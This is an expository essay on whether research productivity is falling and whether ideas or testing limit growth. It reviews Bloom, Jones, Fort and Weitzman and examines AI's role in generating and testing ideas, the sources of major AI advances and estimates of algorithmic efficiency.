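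Later ages and larger teams are good evidence that research has changed, but they don't show how much of the fall in research productivity the burden of knowledge explains. Benjamin Jones uses a model to connect them to growth, but Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that he does not connect them to the economy's output in the data. Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause, that established firms are spending more of their R&D on defending their market position. This would raise measured effort without producing much progress.

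### What counts as an idea?

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, is the best-known criticism of the measurements. Its main objection is about units. Bloom and colleagues assume that one idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage. If one idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose by a factor of about 64,000 between 1971 and 2014, because the number of transistors on a chip was growing more than a million times faster with 18 times as many researchers. The same data are used in both calculations, so they cannot show which assumption is right.

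Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues use different units in different cases. In medicine, they count the years added to life expectancy rather than the percentage increase, on the grounds that life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, according to Guzey and colleagues, but Bloom and colleagues measure them in percentages. When Guzey and colleagues recalculated the medical result using percentages, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.9. When they used a logarithmic measure, which treats each additional year of life as harder to gain than the one before, it rose by a factor of 1.2.

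One objection is that always choosing a unit in which past progress looks steady makes the output of ideas look constant by design, so research productivity falls whenever the number of researchers rises. This is true of the chip calculation, which assumes constant growth of 35%. It is less true of the crop calculations, where measured growth in yields affected the answer. Effort on seed research rose about equally for corn and soybeans, but research productivity fell by a factor of 52 for corn and only 19 for soybeans.

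Bloom and colleagues had already conceded part of this in their paper, writing that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That question matters because people judge growth in living standards in percentages, and a government that wants incomes to rise by 2% every year needs to know how much research that will take. But we can learn little from the answer about whether engineers are running out of ideas. A chip designer in 2014 who added far more transistors than a designer in 1971, but a smaller percentage, had not obviously run out of them. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* agreed that progress was getting harder by this measure, but asked why it should be the benchmark.

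Guzey and colleagues also reject total factor productivity as a measure of innovation, because it can rise without new technology when firms organise their work better or when workers and money move to better firms. Bloom and colleagues accept that some of its growth may not come from innovation, but answer that reasonable corrections would not change the basic result, because research effort has grown so much more than any plausible measure of progress. They are probably right about the direction, since almost all of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in effort.

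### Harder ideas without stagnation

Crawford accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but denies that growth must slow as a result. The equation supports him, since with any β above 0, growth continues at a steady rate as long as research effort keeps growing. The short forum note *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find, but people also get better at finding them because there are more researchers and they work more efficiently. Growth has sped up over the long run, so the second effect has usually been larger. The note attributes the slower growth of the past 50 years partly to a change in the relative size of the two effects.

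It is difficult to keep research effort growing. Doubling it every 13 years means increasing it by more than 5% a year, much faster than the population of any rich country grows. Over the past century these countries did this by moving a larger share of their people and money into research, but that share cannot rise for ever. Once it stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the number of people and their skills. Bloom and colleagues think slower growth in research may already have contributed to the productivity slowdown since about 2000. AI is so important in these models because machines that do research would allow effort to grow without more people.

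### Counting patents instead of growth

Fort, Goldschlag and three other economists separately measured how many ideas research produces and how much growth each idea brings, which Bloom and colleagues had measured together. They matched American patents to US Census Bureau records covering nearly all private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Since patents vary in quality, they also counted breakthrough patents, which resemble later patents much more than earlier ones, and citations from other firms' patents.

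Research spending in their data roughly tripled, and patents per dollar, after inflation, rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose too. If ideas were literally getting harder to find, each dollar should have produced fewer patents.

Patents per dollar did fall among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies relied on, but these firms have become less representative. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to about 30% in the 2010s, with much of the rest going to firms in wholesale, professional services, management and information. Many of these firms are private, so they are missing from the data those studies used.

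They then asked what happens when one firm raises its own research spending. At the start of the period, a firm that spent 10% more on R&D later received about 2.5% more patents; by the end, the increase was nearly 5%. These estimates could be too high if firms raise their spending when they have good projects. For that to explain why the estimates rose, good projects would have to be getting more common, which would not suggest that ideas are running out.

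A third test checked for a general decline in patents per firm over time, after allowing for research spending, using 18 combinations of measures. Only two combinations showed a clear decline, but one of them was patents measured against R&D spending, the most conventional of the 18.

Finally, they found that firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link did not weaken over four decades. But the part of growth not explained by patents, employment, or the firm's size and age fell, particularly after 2002. They conclude that growth is getting harder to find but ideas are not. They suggest that firms may be gaining less from other firms' ideas than they used to, though their data do not establish this.

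Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies keep many inventions secret and patent offices change their standards. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that the ideas firms don't patent could be the ones that matter most for growth and could be getting scarcer. The steady link they find between patents and growth is a reasonable response to the worry that patents have become worthless, but it provides no evidence about unpatented inventions.

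The result from Fort and colleagues also contradicts Charles Jones less directly than their title suggests. If λ is 1, each unit of effort in the equation produces A^(1−β), which rises with A whenever β is below 1. More patents per dollar is therefore compatible with a β like the 0.2 for chips. It would conflict with the 3.4 for the whole economy only if patents measured the same thing as percentage gains in productivity, which is doubtful. Fort and colleagues have a better argument against the 3.4. Bloom and colleagues choose a separate β for each field to fit the data, so the fit cannot test whether accumulated knowledge makes growth harder, because changes in regulation or competition would also affect β.

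*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, is a second study of Census data that found a dollar of R&D raised a firm's productivity more than it used to. It also concluded that the results of R&D go out of date faster, and found signs of much stronger rivalry between firms. These changes could help explain slow growth. If each firm's improvement soon makes a competitor's worthless, research can become more rewarding for every firm while the industry as a whole advances no faster.

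### Finding an idea and putting it to use

These studies show that Americans have had to spend far more on research to keep growth steady, and nobody in the dispute seriously denies that. The cause is harder to identify, because research spending and growth both involve much more than having ideas.

R&D spending covers development as well as research, so it includes most of the cost of building and testing. If clinical trials became twice as expensive while the supply of promising molecules stayed the same, research productivity in medicine would fall, and economists using the usual calculation would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that progress is limited by people's capacity to process ideas, which would also look like a shortage of ideas in these data.

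An idea adds to growth only once people use it. The corn yields in the study by Bloom and colleagues are averages from American farms, so a better seed doesn't raise them until farmers plant it. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell, which is a problem of adoption.

Moore's law may be a poor example of scarce ideas, though it is the most famous one. Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often aimed to double chip density, so chip makers knew for decades what they wanted to do next. Much of the 18-fold increase in researchers must have gone into getting ever smaller transistors to work and building the machines that make them. Some of that work required new ideas, especially at the design step, but total R&D spending doesn't show how much.

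## Testing ideas when they are cheap to produce

Progress can slow even while ideas pile up if building and testing them takes long enough. Weitzman (1998) built a growth model on this possibility in *Recombinant Growth*. He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Combinations multiply so quickly that people eventually can't develop them all. From then on, he argued, growth depends on how fast people can turn candidate ideas into something usable.

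### How combinations outrun testing

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, puts numbers on the argument. It starts with 100 ideas and combines them in pairs. Any n ideas make n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950. Most of these will be useless, but suppose 1% of them work. Each pair that works becomes an idea in its own right, which people can combine with others, just as the light bulb made desk lamps and headlights possible. If testing a pair costs $1 million, the process runs like this:

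| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all | Pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion | – |

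The United States could afford to test every pair through round 5, so more ideas meant faster progress. It could not in round 6, because spending its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion on research would have paid for only 21 million tests.

After that point, growth follows a simple formula. Suppose a country spends a fraction f of its income on tests that cost c each, a fraction p of the tests succeed, and each success adds v to yearly income. With an income of Y, the country runs f·Y/c tests a year, so its income rises by v·p·f·Y/c. Dividing by Y gives:

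growth rate = v·p·f/c

The growth rate does not depend on the number of ideas. A billion more untested pairs would not change it, while halving the cost of a test or doubling the chance of success would double it.

Growth is steady in this formula only if p stays constant, which it may not. In a later model, Charles Jones gives each combination a random productivity. If productivities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, people need on average two tries to beat a productivity of 0, six to beat 1, and more than 3 million to beat 5. The number of combinations also grows explosively in his model, which offsets the increasing difficulty and keeps growth steady. But this requires that people can sort through the combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones.

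It is a big assumption that ideas can be sorted without effort. If ideas can combine in groups of any size, 266 of them make about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No AI could inspect them one by one, so any person or machine sorting them has to ignore nearly all of them without looking. The mathematician Henri Poincaré believed inventors do this, and wrote that useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind.

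### Multiplying the stages

Agrawal and colleagues use the idea of combination in their four-stage model, but they arrive at a less gloomy view of what more ideas can do. Their formula is:

successes per scientist = Q × I × D × T

- Q is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period.
- I is the chance that it then finds an idea good enough to pursue. It rises with the stock of existing knowledge, because there is more to combine.
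- D is the chance that a test of one design succeeds.
- T is the number of tests that a scientist can run in the period.

If Q is 0.5, I is 0.4, D is 0.05 and T is 10, each scientist produces 0.1 successes per period, the product of the four numbers. Doubling any of them doubles the result, unlike in a weak-link chain, where only improving the weakest link helps.

The difference arises because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team has enough scientists to run every necessary test, even if a question and an idea turned up in every period. Some testers are therefore idle whenever ideas run short, and someone is always free to test a new idea. Better designs and faster tests help by reducing the number of scientists the team needs.

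Three of the four numbers are also probabilities, which can't rise above 1, so only the number of tests can grow without limit. In the example, an AI that always supplied both a question and an idea would raise output only fivefold, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The formula describes a laboratory with spare testing capacity, and even there the gains from more ideas are limited.

### Waiting for a fixed number of tests

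Without spare testing capacity, untested ideas accumulate. In the earlier example of a laboratory that designs a hundred molecules a month and can test ten, 1,080 would be waiting after a year, enough for nine years of testing. If one in a hundred works, the laboratory gets one success every ten months on average, however many more molecules it designs.

More ideas can help if the laboratory can screen out bad ones before testing. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 ideas are good, and a quick screen keeps 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 9 good ones and 99 bad ones pass. About one in twelve of these is good, so ten tests now produce 0.83 successes on average. The laboratory needs about 93 ideas a month to fill its ten places, and any beyond that are wasted.

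| Screening before the test | Ideas a month needed to fill ten tests | Successes a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 |
| Keeps 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones | 93 | 0.83 |
| Keeps 90% of good ideas and 1% of bad ones | 529 | 4.8 |

A stricter screen makes extra ideas valuable again, because the laboratory now needs 529 a month. Ideas and screening are complements, so an AI that only produces ideas is worth far less than one that can also identify which are likely to work. Screening also takes resources, and if it requires an expert's time, ideas will wait for the expert instead.

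### Evidence that ideas have become cheap

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in a March 2026 interview (Patel, *Terence Tao*) that AI has driven the cost of generating ideas "down to almost zero", much as the internet did for communication. People can now produce thousands of theories about a single problem, and he thinks checking them is the new bottleneck. Scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus within a few years, but they can't do that for a thousand papers a day, and AI-written submissions are already overwhelming journals.

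Tao's evidence from mathematics comes from a public list of about 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős. By March, AI tools had helped solve around fifty of them. Nearly all of these had received almost no earlier work, and the typical solution combined an obscure technique with a result from the literature. According to Tao, systematic trials found a success rate of 1% or 2% on any given problem, but people hear mainly about the successes. By March, three groups had also run leading models on every problem at once without getting another solution from AI alone.

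These figures describe the models of early 2026, and the success rate has probably risen since. But they illustrate why a low success rate is acceptable when ideas are easy to test. Someone who can easily discard 98 bad proofs will be happy with two good ones, but a chemist who has to synthesise a hundred molecules to find two may not be. Tao also uses AI for early tests of his own ideas. He said at an event described by OpenAI (2026) that he now tries "crazier things", because he can ask a model to check whether an idea fails immediately instead of spending hours on it himself. Such tests lower c in the growth formula.

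The evidence from biology consists mostly of single cases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Co-Scientist, the company's AI research agent, how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. His team had spent most of a decade working out the answer and had not yet published it. Within two days Co-Scientist offered five explanations, and its top choice was the one his team had found. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University and Co-Scientist each picked existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Neither of Peltz's two picks helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's three did.

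Both stories concern the quality of ideas as well as their number. They also come from the company that makes the tool, which presumably chose favorable examples, and two successes with no reported failures are a small sample. In the Penadés case, Co-Scientist's first choice is known to be right only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible explanations and a good reason to test the first one before the others.

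### Can AI systems test their own ideas?

An AI that could carry out the tests itself would shorten the queue. In May 2025, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, argued that current systems could not. They thought AI already generated highly novel ideas, citing among others a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, and that the bottleneck was carrying out the work needed to verify them. They collected results from five tests of research engineering:

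| Test | What the AI has to do | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Win medals in machine-learning competitions | o1-preview | 16.9% |
| PaperBench | Reproduce published papers from scratch | o1 | 26% |
| SciReplicate-Bench | Write working code for published algorithms | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% |
| ML-Dev-Bench | Complete model-development tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the computed results of papers | GPT-4o | 55.6% |

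AI models seemed to do much worse on PaperBench after the code-writing stage. OpenAI's o1 earned 43.4% of the marks for writing code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 1.8% of the marks for getting the code to run and 0.7% of the marks for matching the published results. Because these scores come from different models, we can't tell from them how much of the drop is due to the stage of work.

Zhu and colleagues also had an AI reviewer grade 28 papers written by five AI research systems. The best system averaged 4.63 on a ten-point scale where 6 is acceptable. The reviewer found weak experiments in all 28 papers and questioned the novelty of 25, which counts against the premise that AI's strength is producing ideas. A proposal that raters find original may still lead to a paper with little new in it.

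A year later, the engineering had improved greatly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The answers were not online, so the agents could not look them up. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original researchers then graded its paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

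The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The researchers objected that the choices of data and experiments were unprincipled and that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The logs show that the agents understood the questions and at first proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. They then tried these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

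Each agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision and raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. So the agents had a cheap and fairly accurate check, but they kept failing it and mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. A faster check would have helped them little at that point, because they needed a better experiment or the judgement to start again.

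The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders anyway because ordinary peer review is so erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. To check whether the software around the model caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, and got nearly all the same failures. They plan to try newer models, which may do better.

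Zhu and colleagues were therefore right that implementation held back the systems of 2025, but only partly right about those of 2026. Getting code to run no longer held the newer agents back, so their poor judgement began to matter. They were still limited by their ability to design experiments that would settle the question, which Zhu and colleagues counted as part of implementation.

### Proofs and laboratories

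Testing has become easiest in mathematics. An AI can write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so an expert no longer has to read the proof line by line looking for mistakes, which is the slowest part of judging it. The computer can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to check that this is the intended statement. Agrawal and colleagues add that mathematicians have to judge whether the result is worth having.

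Much of mathematics is not yet available in formal language, so Google DeepMind also built Aletheia, which pairs a system that writes proofs in ordinary language with one that reads them and reports their flaws. In February 2026, mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in a contest called First Proof. Aletheia solved six in the week allowed, the best result by the company's own account. This kind of checker can make mistakes that Lean can't, because it makes the same sort of judgements as the system it checks.

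When results can be checked quickly, a new backlog forms because people still have to read and understand them. Some mathematicians already complain that AI-written proofs are long and hard to follow, and Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them. A computer can confirm a thousand theorems overnight without anyone understanding them. This matters more in mathematics than in some fields, because mathematicians often value a hard problem for the methods they develop while solving it. Software has a similar backlog, because AI can write code faster than colleagues can review it.

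Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. Cells take time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish, however good the hypothesis. Automation mainly increases the number of tests a laboratory can run at once. A robot can run a thousand cultures side by side, but each culture takes as long as before. A project that needs five three-week rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, will take fifteen weeks with one robot or with a hundred. Only better predictions can shorten it, by making some rounds unnecessary.

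In materials science, AI can propose candidates much faster than a laboratory can make them. GNoME, an AI system that predicts which crystals are stable, identified 380,000 candidates among more than two million possible structures. A-Lab, a laboratory run largely by robots, made 41 inorganic materials that Zhu and colleagues describe as novel in 17 days. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 430 years to make all of GNoME's candidates. Researchers don't need all of them, so the practical problem is choosing a few hundred to make.

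Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage. It has also set up a conventional laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London.

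Simulating an experiment costs less than running it, but the results may not hold for real materials. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to build a model that searches for porous materials able to capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics objected that the candidates it picked were poor at binding the gas, and one wished that "they had computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the researchers replied that they had aimed to try out more sophisticated methods, not to identify new materials conclusively. Drug developers face a similar problem when a quick laboratory test wrongly predicts what a drug will do in patients.

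Better predictions also seem to increase the demand for testing. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli, who found that after AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions of protein shapes. We would expect this if prediction and testing are complements, and it suggests that the laboratories thought the extra tests were worth paying for.

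### The right question

All of this assumes that people know what to test. A sceptic could say that good questions and concepts are scarcer than ideas or tests, and that the ideas AI produces easily mostly answer questions nobody needed to ask. Tao's examples give this some support. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system, but his model predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. Anyone choosing between the two models on accuracy would have rejected the better idea. Accepting it also meant giving up the belief that objects naturally come to rest, a belief that made a moving Earth seem absurd.

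Johannes Kepler's work on planetary orbits supports the people who emphasise testing. He believed a beautiful theory that the spacing of the planets matched a set of nested geometric solids. But it was off by about 10% compared with Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times as precise as any before them, and adjusting the circular orbits did not make it fit. The same data later led him to elliptical orbits, which finally outperformed Ptolemy's model. Without Brahe's decades of measurement, Kepler could not have seen the misfit or worked out the ellipses.

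Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, rested on only six planets. Johann Bode later fitted a different rule to the planets' distances, which correctly predicted where Uranus and the asteroid Ceres would be found but failed badly for Neptune. Both patterns came from a handful of numbers, and only further observations could show which was real. An AI that searches for patterns will produce many more laws like Bode's than like Kepler's, so the better it is at finding them, the more new data its users will need to test them.

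More follows from a fruitful concept than from an ordinary correct result. In the growth formula it raises v, and often p as well, because it helps people choose which combinations to try. Patel's example is the bit, the unit of information, which engineers at Bell Labs introduced in the 1940s among many papers on the details of sending signals. Tao doubts that anyone can judge such an idea when it appears, because its value depends on what others later do with it. If he is right, neither Lean nor a robot laboratory can identify the next one. Faster testing can still help indirectly, by letting people find out sooner which concepts are fruitful.

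AI can also help people find new questions. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who knew that a defendant's appearance strongly predicts whether a judge will order detention before trial. An algorithm altered police photographs to make release more likely, and people then compared the original and altered versions and described what had changed. They named two features, how well groomed the defendant was and how full the face was. Grooming is an obvious guess, but few people would have thought to ask about full faces. A further study would be needed to show whether a full face actually sways judges.

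## What the main advances in AI came from

Tao's doubt that anyone can recognise a fruitful idea when it first appears fits the recent history of AI. Four advances since 2012 contributed most to today's systems, and researchers had published most of the parts of each one years, sometimes decades, earlier. People who think ideas are scarce and those who credit computing power or engineering all find support in this history.

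### Deep networks for images

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them a little at a time until the network's answers match a set of examples. A deep network does its calculation in many layers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a deep network, now called AlexNet, in a yearly contest to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, AlexNet missed the right label on 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on visual features that people had designed by hand.

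Little in AlexNet was new. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima had proposed layers that detect the same pattern in every part of an image. Backpropagation, a method for working out how much each parameter contributed to an error, became widely known in 1986, and Yann LeCun used it to train image networks in 1989. The most recent part was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. Hinton's group published it a few months before the contest.

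Data and hardware had been missing. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li's group released ImageNet, a collection of photographs that it had paid thousands of online workers to label. The contest used 1.2 million of these photographs for training. Krizhevsky wrote code that split the network across two graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games, and training took five or six days. Sutskever told Patel that researchers in the 1990s had lacked computers this powerful.

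### The transformer

Before 2017, most leading language systems used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a 1997 design that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Because it has to finish each word before starting the next, extra chips speed it up less than they otherwise would. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets a translation program look back at the words of the original that matter most for the next word. In 2017 eight researchers at Google removed the running memory and kept the attention. Their design, the transformer, lets a chip compare every word of a text with every other at the same time.

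The Google team borrowed most of the other parts, including shortcuts that carry a signal past each layer (2015) and a method of keeping signals at a steady size (2016). They trained their larger model for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs for their main test. Their paper's main result was better machine translation with less computation for training. Nobody yet knew how the design would perform with thousands of times more computing power.

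### Scaling language models

OpenAI combined the transformer with the older idea that a model trained to predict the next word in a large amount of text would also learn other skills. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the model's error fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text and computing power. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, so the new step was to spend heavily based on such curves. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. That is nearly 8,000 times as many as all the experiments in the transformer paper combined, according to Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

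Sutskever thinks companies liked this recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest. A company that buys more data and chips knows it will get some result, while research may produce nothing.

The recipe also needed a lot of engineering. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory runs out, and chips sit idle while others finish. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that much of the research on models in these years went into easing these limits so that developers could use more computing power.

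The first version of the recipe wasted computing power. Kaplan's curves implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should increase about 3.2 times. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about as much computing power.

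### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check.

The basic mathematical rule for this kind of training dates from 1992. In 2022 researchers at Google showed that large models did better when the prompt included worked examples, and another group that year trained a model on the working that had led it to correct answers. OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a similar one in January 2025. During training, its model's score on a mathematics contest for American school students rose from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek later said that this stage used 512 chips and cost $294,000, but the company had started from a language model whose final training run alone cost about $5.6 million.

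The older idea probably needed that larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to reason would have been a waste of time. Once the base model was good enough, this kind of training could improve it a great deal. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. By its account, 18 months of improvement came entirely from later stages of training and from more computing power for reinforcement learning.

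### Computing power, ideas or engineering

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs, and that this helps for a while, but simple, general methods that can use more computing power then do better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that computing power also helps indirectly, because researchers who have more of it can run more experiments to check their ideas.

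The four advances fit Sutton's account well. AlexNet learned its own visual features, the transformer dropped the assumption that a program should read in order, and GPT-3 used almost the same design as GPT-2. However, Sutton's lesson is mostly about which ideas are worth having. More computing power helped the LSTM far less than it helped the transformer, so somebody still had to find a method that could use it.

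Patel and Han give the strongest recent evidence that advances in AI came from engineering, and from data in particular. They trained small models on different combinations of model design and training text, using one published design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured the computing power each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and moving from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7.

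Most of the gain from data came from filtering the web better. Some of that filtering was learned, since the 2025 collection used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model, so the gain is not purely evidence for human judgement over Sutton's general methods. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text. Their tests largely miss the value of designs that keep training stable at very large sizes.

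Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many things to see what happened, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when everyone did the same thing because they knew it would work. He allows a few years of error either way. He thinks making models a hundred times larger would still help but would not transform everything, so the field has to go back to research with much bigger computers. The periods are less tidy than this, since o1 appeared during the age of scaling.

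### How many chips a decisive experiment needs

Sutskever's argument depends on researchers being able to prove a new idea without the world's largest computers. He notes that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's.

Barnett's study supports him. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, that went into two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing each had taken. About half could each have been developed on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip released in 2022. About half could also each have been developed with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the 36 needed almost no total computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic,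 though testing them could still require many chips at once.

The amount of computation required is rising, however. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew about 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Barnett's figures also understate the computation used in the whole process, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and later teams often did the large-scale checking.

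Patel said the transformer became the standard design only because people kept confirming its value at larger and larger sizes, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a company with fifty ideas could tell which one was the next transformer without as much computing power as its rivals. By public estimates, companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that his rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects.

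Sutskever's answer explains why a small company can compete on research, but it does not solve the problem of misleading small tests. For example, later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small size of his models. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A method that does worse in a small test could also do better in a large one. The idea behind GPT-3 was size itself, so no small experiment could have shown what it would do. Sutskever's claim therefore holds for finding an idea and getting the first evidence for it, but much less well for verifying it.

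Developments since the interview also bear on his view that the field is short of ideas. In 2025, AI agents struggled to get research code to run, while those that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 did all the engineering without help. In September 2026, Patel and Han credited reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the previous two years. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data probably explain this.

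As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the gains came largely from extending an idea that was already public by early 2025. Progress was rapid despite a shortage of new ideas on the scale of the transformer. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because companies now keep their best methods secret, and Sutskever declined to describe his own approach. His main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people do, and better scores on familiar kinds of task would not remove that limit.

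### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic efficiency improves when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of AI capability. If a new method matches an old one with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. By this measure, progress looks very fast, but estimates of its speed vary widely.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true progress could be far slower, partly because the method assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at the same time.

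Other estimates measure different things. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2's error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute newer models need to match older ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses records from NanoGPT, a public competition to train a small model quickly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, as Patel and Han did.

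| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency multiplies each year by |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's error, 2019–2026 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10 (80% interval 2–50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Fixed data and model size | 1.6 |
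| Patel and Han | Design only, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.2 |
| Patel and Han | Design and data together, small models | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at small scale, 2012–2023 | under 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the largest scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |

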